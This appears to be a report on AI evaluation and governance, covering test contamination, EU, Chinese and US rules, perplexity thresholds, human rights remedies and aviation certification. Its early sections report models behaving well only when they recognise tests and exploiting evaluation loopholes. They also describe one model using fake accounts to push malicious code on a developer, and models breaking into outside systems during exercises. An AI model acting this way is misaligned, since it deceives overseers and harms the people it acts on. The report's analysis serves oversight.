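METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so greater access did not let the public see more of the evidence. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern when speed is part of the risk. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar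 to that of its own risk staff. Several reviewers who independently reach the same conclusion would be more convincing than one, provided they do not all depend on data the company has selected.

### Why a good test result can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. If its questions have leaked onto the internet, a model may have learned the answers in training. Suppose that a model can really solve 60% of a 500-question medical benchmark, but 100 of the questions were in its training text and it gets all of those right:

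(100 + 0.6 × 400)/500 = 68%

The extra eight points do not indicate how the model will treat a new patient. New test questions solve this problem as long as they stay secret, but they do not prevent saturation, in which the best models score so close to full marks that evaluators can no longer use the benchmark to distinguish between them or measure how much more they could do.

A more troublesome possibility is that the model recognises the test. Bengio and colleagues reported that this had become more common, and that models also exploit loopholes in evaluations. Consider a model that breaks its rules in 10% of real tasks but always behaves when it recognises a test, which it does nine times out of ten. Testers would observe:

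0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

If the next version recognises 95% of tests, testers will observe unsafe behaviour in only 0.5% of them. The model will seem twice as safe, although it behaves exactly the same with customers.

During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A lower failure rate cannot settle the disagreement, because either cause would produce one. To investigate further, testers could make the test look more like real work or check records of ordinary use for the same behaviour.

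Making tests realistic can create hazards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models broke into outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic missed one of the cases in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, and found no others as serious in a later search of about 481 million. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that customers' versions have, as is normal in tests of maximum ability. Such tests measure what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, not how the finished product behaves.

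Testing a model without its users can distort a result even more. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave ten medical scenarios to three chatbots, which identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they worked alone. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, most of whom had a chatbot to help them. Those with a chatbot identified a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users left out important symptoms, and some did not accept the right answer when the chatbot offered it.

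The trial tested chatbots from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking about symptoms that patients leave out. The gap still matters more than the exact numbers, because a developer could report the 95% honestly and a health ministry that relied on it would badly misjudge the help patients were getting.

### Joint tests across ten languages

Several governments have set up public institutes to test AI models. An international network formed in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the United States and the European Union. China is not a member. The network has no power over developers, but its members can compare methods and share the work of testing in languages that a single institute could not cover.

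In early 2025 Singapore's institute led a test of two models that anyone could download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Testers from nine members covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to draw out five kinds of failure: breaches of privacy, help with violent crime, help with non-violent crime, copying of protected work, and vulnerability to jailbreaks (wordings that get round a model's safeguards). Both another AI model and people who spoke the languages graded the answers.

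The strength of the safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. The AI grader also agreed with the human graders less reliably in some languages than in others. A developer that relies on an automatic grader could therefore miss faults in the languages where its model is weakest.

The exercise was better at exposing problems with the testing method than at measuring risk. If the testers had divided 6,000 prompts evenly, each language would have had 600, or 120 for each kind of harm. When 10% of 120 answers are unsafe, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The testers could detect that a model failed three times as often in another language as in English, but not that it failed slightly more often. They were also very unlikely to find an error that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

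A later exercise tested agents instead of chatbots, with tasks on leaked personal data, fraud and cybersecurity. Agents are harder to grade because they may take unsafe steps to reach a safe result, so graders have to read every step. Still, the joint tests are among the few in which a country such as Kenya has helped design the questions.

### The European Union's duties and its computing threshold

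The EU's AI Act is the main binding law aimed at general-purpose models themselves. Every developer that offers one in the EU must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Under the Act, a smaller group of models has "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. Developers of these models must also test them, including by deliberately attacking them, and must reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

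The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Engineers can estimate this figure with a rule of thumb:

Calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × 100,000,000,000 × 15,000,000,000,000 = 9 × 10²⁴

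calculations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens the total rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can try to persuade the Commission that the model is not a systemic risk after all.

Counting the calculations used in training has the advantage that developers know the total before training ends, and it doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests. However, the total measures how much computation went into a model, not how dangerous the model is. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, and a small model trained on a large model's answers can gain much of the larger model's skill. A threshold that covered only the strongest models in 2023 will therefore miss some strong models and include some that have become ordinary.

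The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It considers the model's reach, among other factors, and the law presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. This criterion comes closer than any capability test to addressing the problem of 10,000 clinics relying on one model, but it doesn't measure whether those users could carry on if the model failed.

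The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Its safety chapter asks a developer to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, test the model, use independent evaluators in most cases, and send a report to the Commission's AI Office before release. Every developer must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation. It must also look for other risks, including risks to public health, which could include a widespread fault in medical advice. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that it complies with the law in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

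The 2026 amendments delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which Irigoyen and colleagues define as systems whose malfunction could affect safety, fundamental rights or well-being. The amendments did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties and impose fines |
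| 2 August 2027 | Models already on sale before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys |

The developer of a large model will face enforceable duties under the EU AI Act for more than a year before the Act's high-risk rules apply to a firm that uses the model to screen job applicants. Regulating developers first is defensible because one developer can correct a fault for thousands of deployers. But the developer's report will not cover mistakes that the firm introduces when it adapts the model.

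### China's filing rules and Framework 2.0

Chinese law requires some testing before release. Irigoyen and colleagues explain that, under the country's 2023 interim measures, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with regulators. In 2024, a national standards committee issued technical requirements that include a pass mark. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

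That gives inspectors something definite to check, which most Western frameworks lack. But a model that gives unacceptable answers to 99 out of 1,000 questions would still pass. Many of the questions concern politically forbidden content, so passing is weak evidence that a model gives sound medical advice or could not help an attacker.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the same committee published in September 2025, is guidance and much broader. It covers faults in models, dangers in how people use them and wider effects on society. These risks include misuse of open models and loss of human control. The framework proposes grading risk by how capable a system is and where and how widely people use it, so a moderately capable model in every hospital could be graded riskier than a stronger one in a single laboratory. It gives no formula for combining these factors and sets no risk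 level at which a developer must stop.

Chinese and Western documents now name many of the same extreme dangers, which would help if governments ever negotiated common thresholds. They would also have to agree on tests, and on whether China and the United States would accept results from each other's laboratories, which would be harder than agreeing on a list of dangers.

### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

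The United States has no equivalent federal law. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", a term the Trump administration uses for AI in general. The accord's commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". The commitments include internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and the White House is considering whether to give them legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

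The Accord's first deadline is 31 December 2026, by which date the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

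The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor might check, which is a little odd. As under ISO/IEC 42001, each company sets its own limits, and it also chooses and pays its auditor. The commitments could still help at companies that have had no regular outside scrutiny, particularly if auditors see internal models and publish what they find. METR's experience suggests that the terms of access and publication will matter more than when the auditor is hired.

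### The perplexity dispute

Standards for safety controls are of little use unless companies agree when stronger controls should apply. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested the idea could help carry out the Accord.

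To measure perplexity, researchers show a model text it has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each word that actually came next:

Loss = average of −ln(p)

Perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its average loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

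Loss is an attractive measure because it changes smoothly and has not saturated as benchmarks have. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called it an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be. He published the company's own loss curve in reply, but argued against basing a limit on loss.

His main objection concerns the way developers now improve models. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems or following instructions, and loss does not register the gain. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Anthropic's comparison of four OpenAI models:

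| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss and would have reached a limit on loss first, yet o3 was more capable. According to oaoage, Kaplan also warned that developers could change the measured loss by altering how they train or evaluate a model, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not the loss values themselves.

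A cap might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate that capability at a fixed perplexity rises about 52% as fast as it does among the best such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. On the central estimate, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years (1/0.52) under a cap. Ivanov doubts that the result applies to the leading closed models, whose developers would put everything into other methods under a cap.

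Kaplan instead proposes combining measures of general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These describe the danger better, but the last two are much harder to measure, and METR's reviews show how unsure informed people can remain about them. The proposals could work together, with loss as an early signal and Kaplan's measures as the basis for what a company must do. Neither would detect a model that confuses two medicines, because a model can predict text very well and still make that mistake.

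### Who can enforce a threshold

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it in the EU. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine is for breaking the AI Act, which a developer does not necessarily do by crossing its own risk threshold. Chinese regulators can suspend a service in China. Britain's institute tests models before release with developers' permission and cannot block a release.

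In the United States, enforcement comes mainly from the states. Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. The law makes these voluntary promises binding, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. Calvin made a related charge against Anthropic, which wrote a separate compliance framework alongside its main one. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin called the new document weaker and said it had no binding rules on internal use of models. In response, Amodei again cited the need for flexibility.

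Under the Seoul commitments, companies should share sensitive details with "trusted actors", including their home governments. The US and Chinese governments may therefore learn things that the Kenyan or Eritrean governments will not. Reports under the European Code go to the AI Office, and other governments mostly see what developers choose to publish.

### What a country without a testing institute can check

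A health ministry with no AI specialists can still read a developer's framework and ask whether anyone tested the current version of the model in the languages its patients speak. It can also run a modest test through the public chatbot. If doctors grade 300 realistic conversations and find no harmful answers, the ministry can be about 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers is below 1 in 100 for questions like those. At five minutes per conversation, the grading takes 25 hours. The doctors should keep their questions secret and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model.

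They should also have ordinary people type some of the questions, given what happened in the Oxford trial. A test of this size cannot detect rare errors, but it would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one Tigrinya conversation in twenty. The ministry could then warn clinics or refuse to buy the product, but it could not make the developer fix the fault.

From outside, the ministry cannot confirm how much computing power went into a model, what the model could do without its safeguards, or whether the company uses a stronger model internally. Models that anyone can download are a partial exception, because a university with enough hardware can remove the safeguards and test the model without them. Otherwise, the ministry so far has to rely on the word of the developer, a reviewer working on the developer's terms, or a foreign government.

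## Human rights duties, impact assessment and remedy

A health ministry that cannot inspect a model still has duties to the patients the model harms. Those duties come from human rights treaties, which apply to harm from any kind of product, so nobody has to settle first whether a chatbot is a medical device. The treaties are much less useful for obtaining compensation from a foreign company.

### What states owe under the human rights covenants

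The two main treaties, both from 1966, are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. More than 170 states have joined each. The first protects life and privacy, among other things, and requires states to give victims an effective remedy. The second includes a right to the highest attainable standard of health, which each state must realise step by step as far as its resources allow. Nearly every state has also joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes a child's best interests a primary consideration.

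Lawyers say a state must respect, protect and fulfil these rights. A state respects the right to health by keeping harmful chatbots out of its clinics, and protects it by regulating the companies that offer chatbots to the public. It might fulfil the right by staffing a telephone line where teenagers in distress can talk to a person instead of a chatbot.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) describe the state's duty to protect as a standard of conduct, so a state is not automatically responsible when a company abuses human rights. The state breaches its duty if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the abuse. A government that had no way of knowing about a chatbot's fault would probably not be in breach, but one that ignored repeated warnings from paediatricians might be.

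The United States and China, home to almost all the leading developers, have each ratified only one of the covenants. China has ratified the covenant on economic and social rights and the children's convention, but has only signed the covenant on civil and political rights. The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, but neither of the other two treaties. A claim that the United States failed to protect someone's health would therefore have to rest on the right to life, which is harder to apply to bad diet advice.

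### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. Under the treaty, states must identify and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, keep records, and require testing "where appropriate". They must also set up independent oversight, let people complain to an authority, and take account of children's particular needs.

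The convention is not yet in force. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Japan and Canada but not China, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU its first Party, but the treaty will bind nobody until five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, at least three of them from member states, since the EU is not one. If all four arrived before the end of December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

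It also leaves a good deal out:

- National defence falls outside the convention altogether.
- States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.
- Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights.
- Each state chooses how to deal with private companies that are not acting for a public authority.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security exemption a "blanket" one. The word is a fair description of who is covered, because the treaty's explanatory report extends the exemption to any type of organisation doing security work, but it is less fair about what they may do, since the treaty still expects them to comply with human rights law.

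How a state chooses to cover companies matters more for a public chatbot. It can apply the convention's main chapters to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option. The EU will use its AI Act to apply the chapters to companies that sell or use AI in the EU, which does not protect a child in Nairobi. Ukraine chose other measures without naming any, and the database contains no declaration from the United States.

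Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces how successive drafts reduced protection, partly by regulating companies only indirectly. The negotiators settled contentious points in confidential meetings, so outsiders cannot tell which governments asked for what. Stoyanova thinks the treaty could still have force despite its vague wording. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and the AI convention's principles on transparency or reliability could shape its judgments. That would take years, and the court hears cases only against Council of Europe member states.

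### UNESCO's Recommendation and its two assessments

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence covers far more countries because it is soft law. All 193 states that were members in November 2021 adopted it. The United States was not a member then, rejoined in 2023, and has given notice that it will leave at the end of December 2026. The Recommendation rejects using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, and urges governments not to hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

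UNESCO built two tools to put the Recommendation into practice. In the readiness assessment, a local team reviews a country's laws, economy, education, culture and technical infrastructure, and reports what is missing. It might find that the country has a data protection law but no staff to enforce it. The ethical impact assessment covers a single system, and UNESCO designed it mainly for public bodies that buy AI. Officials first describe the system's purpose and the people it affects, then work through questions based on the Recommendation's principles, ideally before they sign the contract.

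Neither tool sets a passing score. An education ministry buying a tutoring chatbot for its schools could use the impact assessment to ask the supplier who had tested it with 13-year-olds, and in which languages. Teenagers who download the same chatbot at home don't benefit from the assessment, because no official buys it for them.

### The Guiding Principles and what a company should do

The Guiding Principles cover that case, since they apply to every company whatever its size, sector or location. John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, drafted them for the UN, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They restate states' existing human rights duties, add a responsibility for companies to respect human rights, and call for remedies when states or companies fail to meet these. The UN said that the principles create no new obligations in international law.

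Shift's *Pillar 2*, a guide to companies' human rights responsibilities, lists three things a company needs: a public commitment, a due diligence process, and a way to repair harm it causes or contributes to. According to Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 17*, due diligence covers harm linked to a company's products through its business relationships, as well as harm the company causes or contributes to. A company that is only linked to harm should press its partner to change but does not have to compensate the victims.

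This distinction gives each firm in an AI supply chain a reason to describe itself as merely linked. A UN expert group on business and human rights addresses this problem in the UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), using the example of Spain's national football league. Spain's data protection authority fined the league over biometric identification in stadiums, and the league contested the fine, arguing that it was not the one processing the data.

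### Due diligence for a homework app

A hypothetical developer in California sells access to its model to a London company that runs a homework app with 2 million teenage users in 40 countries. Some of the teenagers ask the app how to lose weight, and its advice to fast puts some of them in hospital.

Due diligence would begin by identifying who could be harmed. The London company would list the AI systems it uses and consult teenagers, who are most at risk, and doctors who treat eating disorders, in Britain and other countries. Under the Guiding Principles, unlike under ISO 31000, harm to the child counts regardless of the company's objectives.

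The company should next work to prevent harms, starting with the most severe. The expert group judges severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can repair it. A leak of 10,000 email addresses affects more people than advice that puts 50 children in hospital, but the company should address the advice first because some of those children may never fully recover. It could block diet advice for users under 18 and show them the number of a local helpline. It cannot retrain the model and, as a single small customer, has little influence over a large developer.

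The UN Human Rights Council report sensibly points out that many firms buy from the same developers, so they can warn each other about faults and make demands together. If 300 companies that serve children refused to renew their contracts until the developer fixed a fault, it would probably do so. The companies could also require such fixes in their contracts from the start, along with a right to see documentation that the developer might prefer to keep as a trade secret.

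The company then has to track whether its fix works. It might ask clinicians to grade a monthly sample of conversations, split by age and language, and compare the results with the complaints it receives. The expert group cites the clothing retailer H&M, which puts all its AI projects through a checklist and reviews each product regularly after launch. The example shows that a large company can run such a process, but it doesn't show that the process reduced harm.

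Communicating means telling teenagers and parents about the fault in words they understand, with or without a formal report. Remedy could include an apology, payment for treatment and a correction to the app. Under the Guiding Principles, complaint channels should also be accessible and predictable. A 14-year-old in Nairobi should be able to complain in Swahili, without a lawyer, and find out when to expect a reply.

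The expert group wrote mostly about narrow AI (systems built for one task). According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), the UN human rights office and the consultancy BSR began work in July 2026 on due diligence tools for teams that adapt general-purpose models, and they plan to publish a guide in early 2027. The guide would suit the London company well.

### Why the evidence stays hidden

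Now suppose the London company skipped all this. Each year, one user in 10,000 would have gone to hospital with an eating disorder anyway, and the app's advice adds one more in every 20,000:

2,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 200 admissions without the bad advice

2,000,000 × 1/20,000 = 100 extra admissions

Spread evenly over 40 countries, the extra cases come to two or three in each.

| | Admissions expected without the bad advice | Admissions with it | Usual variation from year to year |
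|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 5 | 7.5 | about 2 |
| All 40 countries | 200 | 300 | about 14 |

A rise from five cases to seven or eight in one country looks like an ordinary bad year, and no health ministry would investigate it. The combined rise across all 40 countries is about seven times the usual variation, far too large for chance. But somebody would have to collect the figures from every country, and doctors would have to ask their patients which apps they use.

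Even with the full figures, individual families would struggle to win in court. The app caused 100 of the 300 admissions, so there is a one-in-three chance that it caused any particular one. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. On the statistics alone, every family would lose, even though the app put 100 children in hospital. Some courts have relaxed this rule for diseases such as asbestos-related cancers, but a family could not rely on a court doing so.

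A record of the conversation would be much stronger evidence than statistics. If it showed the app telling a girl to stop eating for days, and her doctor confirmed that she did, a judge could find that the advice caused her illness. The London company and the developer keep such records, but may have deleted this one under an ordinary privacy policy. The Council of Europe convention would require states to ensure that affected people can get enough information to contest a decision made with AI or, in some cases, the use of the system. That requirement applies more clearly to a refused loan than to advice a child chose to follow.

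### Where a family could sue

A Kenyan family could first sue in Kenya. Kenya has a duty to protect people on its territory, and its judges have been willing to hear claims against foreign technology companies. In April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that it could hear a case accusing Facebook's algorithms of spreading incitement during Ethiopia's civil war, although Facebook's owner, Meta, is American. If the family won but neither company had money in Kenya, the family would have to ask a court in London or California to enforce the judgment.

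England might be a better place for the family to start. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let about 1,800 Zambian villagers sue Vedanta, then a London-based mining group, over pollution from a subsidiary's copper mine, partly because they could not have paid for such a complex case in Zambia. The family could rely on that reasoning against the London company. The company would probably reply that the developer trained the fault into the model. A small app company might also go bankrupt before paying anyone.

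The remaining possible defendant is the developer, which has the most money and control. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled against six people from Mali who said traffickers had forced them as children to work on cocoa farms that supplied Nestlé. It held that a company's general decision-making in the United States was not enough to support a claim under the Alien Tort Statute for abuses abroad. The Kenyan family would therefore have to use ordinary product liability law, and an American judge could still decide that the case belonged in Kenya.

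Product liability has become a more promising route to remedy. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI in a case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death. Settlements give families money sooner, but they leave courts elsewhere without a ruling to follow.

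Governments have few obligations to close these gaps. According to the United Nations, international human rights law generally neither requires nor forbids states to regulate what their companies do abroad. Some treaty committees want states to do more. In a 2021 climate case, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child reasoned that a state can owe duties to children abroad when it controls the source of the harm. By that logic, Britain could owe duties to the app's users in Kenya, but the committee's views do not bind governments. The committee also rejected the complaint because the children had not first tried national courts.

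The cost of suing might stop the families before a court considered any of this law. If each family had lost $20,000 and a cross-border case cost $500,000, none would sue alone. A hundred families would have $2 million at stake together, but they live in 40 countries and do not know about each other. They could complain free of charge to the British or American contact point for the OECD's guidelines on multinational companies. Officials there can offer mediation, but cannot make a company attend or pay.

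The Global Network Initiative reported that participants at a meeting in Geneva on 8 July 2026, the day after the Dialogue closed, asked for training for judges and workable rules on liability and remedy. Most of the 180 participants came from civil society, foundations, standards bodies and universities, so the request shows what advocates want more than what governments will accept. Training judges is a good idea, because judges who have never seen a chatbot's records will not know what to ask for.

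### The rules for the UN's own AI

UN agencies also use AI, sometimes on people with little power to object, such as refugees. In September 2022 the UN's Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of its agencies, endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI. Under these principles, which draw on the UNESCO Recommendation, an agency should define a purpose for each system, do no harm, protect privacy, keep humans in control and accept responsibility for the results.

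The 2024 model policy framework is a template that each organisation adapts into rules for its own staff. While a task force was drafting it, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) recommended that UN bodies "put in place or update" internal policies on AI. That suggests some still had no policy, or an outdated one, nearly two years after the principles.

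Policies are weak evidence of compliance, because even a complete set would not show that staff follow them. An auditor would have to check at each agency whether, for example, a refugee chatbot had a written purpose, a risk assessment in the refugees' languages and a person who reads the complaints.

Remedy is the weakest part because national courts generally cannot hear claims against the UN, which has immunity under a 1946 treaty. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people, and in 2016 an American appeals court held that the victims could not sue. Somebody harmed by a UN agency's chatbot would have to rely on the agency's own complaints process. The UN would be in a stronger position to ask companies to provide independent remedies if it provided them itself.

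### Whether human rights law is a universal baseline

Human rights law has a better claim to be universal than any AI-specific instrument. Every state has joined at least one major human rights treaty, and a child's right to health does not depend on whether the harm came from a homework app, a search engine or a doctor. This law is also already in place, while negotiating a new text could take a decade. The UN expert group records calls for a new treaty on AI and human rights, but the Council of Europe's experience suggests that negotiators would probably weaken it to attract signatures.

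The baseline is less secure politically. At the Geneva Dialogue, the EU, Australia and Uruguay tied AI to international human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Türkiye and Japan did not mention them either. States remain bound by their treaties whatever they leave out of a speech, and the Group of 77 and China may have had other priorities for a short statement about access to technology. Still, officials who do not raise human rights in their speeches are unlikely to base an inspection system on them.

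The lack of a technical test is a more serious objection. An engineer who reads the covenant cannot tell whether one harmful answer in 100,000 is acceptable, how many conversations to grade, or how to detect a model that behaves well only in tests. Stoyanova acknowledges that human rights standards for AI are still imprecise. Negligence law also began without numerical standards, and judges worked out over many cases what reasonable care meant for surgeons and drivers. They had time to do so because surgery changes more slowly than AI models, which can change with every software update.

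Human rights law can nevertheless improve a technical test by determining whose results the tester has to report. An average can hide a high error rate in one language, so the ban on discrimination is a good reason to require separate results for each language, and for children and adults. Doctors, engineers and a regulator willing to choose a number would have to set the limit.

Enforcement against companies is weak, but the rules are still changing. In 2024 the EU turned parts of the Guiding Principles into a legal duty of due diligence for large companies, backed by fines. It has since narrowed the law to the very largest firms and postponed it until 2029. The law also concentrates on companies' own operations and their suppliers, so it may well not cover harm to customers from a chatbot's answers.

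## Certification and recognition of safety across borders

A health ministry that cannot test an AI model might rely on another country's test, as governments already do for aircraft and cars. Britain, for example, accepts the Kenyan aviation authority's certificate for a Kenyan airliner instead of repeating the certification itself. An agreement by which one country accepts another's tests or certificates is called mutual recognition. It avoids much repeated work, but a mistake by one authority can then affect every country that trusts it.

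### How the Chicago Convention works

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in December 1944, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. ICAO's Council, which the members elect, adopts standards on matters such as airworthiness, pilots' licences and runways. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination notes that a standard needs a two-thirds majority and that companies can comment but cannot vote.

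Each country writes the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) into its own law. Its aviation authority then certifies the aircraft on its register and licenses their crews. Other ICAO members must recognise those certificates and licences if the rules they were issued under meet ICAO's minimum standards.

A country may depart from an ICAO standard, but it must notify ICAO of the difference. For example, if a country gives its airline pilots medical checks less often than the standard requires, their licences must note the shortfall, and the pilots need permission from every other country they fly to.

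New designs go through a separate approval process. The authority in the manufacturer's home country issues a type certificate, and other countries accept it under agreements with that country, usually after some review of their own.

Since 1999 ICAO has also audited its members. The auditors examine the national authority, not individual airlines, and check whether it has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a way to make airlines fix problems. ICAO publishes a score for each country. The world average has been roughly 70% in recent years, with some countries above 95% and others below 40%.

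ICAO cannot fine a country or ground an aircraft, but other governments act on what it finds. In 2015 its auditors concluded that Thailand had not properly checked airlines before licensing them. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and ICAO displayed a red flag beside Thailand's name on its website until 2017. Thailand re-examined its airlines one by one to get the flag removed.

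### Whether the same rules apply in Kabul and New York

At the United Nations safety session in Geneva, Leonardo Cervera Navas, a senior official at the European Data Protection Supervisor, offered aviation as a model for AI. Cervera Navas argued that flying is very risky but works "extremely well" because the same safety rules apply to planes in Kabul and New York.

Aviation's minimum standards are the same in every country, and fewer than one scheduled flight in a million ends in a fatal accident. But countries may give notice that their own rules differ, and audit scores show that they enforce the standards very unevenly. In 2010, for example, the EU banned every airline certified in Afghanistan from its airspace, and the ban was still in place in 2025.

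Aviation safety depends on common rules, audits of the authorities that enforce them, the power to turn aircraft away, and accident investigations whose lessons are shared. An AI treaty that only set common rules would copy just the easiest part of this system.

When countries accept another country's safety certification, a mistake by even a strong authority can affect them all. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and other countries accepted the design. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software relied on a single faulty sensor. The crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and European regulators carried out their own review before letting it fly again.

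Suppose that three authorities each have a 10% chance of missing a particular fault. If they check the design independently, the chance that all three miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Suppose one authority misses a fault 1 time in 10, and two others accept its certificate without testing. The chance that the fault gets past all three is then also 1 in 10. Separate tests would lower that chance, but by less than if the authorities' errors were independent, because authorities that use the same test tend to miss the same faults. Still, recognition makes one authority's error a common-cause failure that affects every country accepting the certificate, so countries need a quick way to withdraw a bad one.

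### Type approval for vehicles

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments write common rules for vehicles. Its main treaty dates from 1958 and now has 62 parties, many of them outside Europe. By 2019 they had agreed on 149 regulations on subjects such as brakes and tyres (UNECE, 2019). Each party chooses which regulations to apply.

To sell a new headlamp, for example, a manufacturer submits the design to the approval authority of any country that applies the headlamp regulation. A laboratory tests samples for the authority, which then approves the type. The manufacturer certifies that every lamp it sells is identical to the approved one. Each lamp carries an E in a circle with a number for the country that approved it, such as 1 for Germany.

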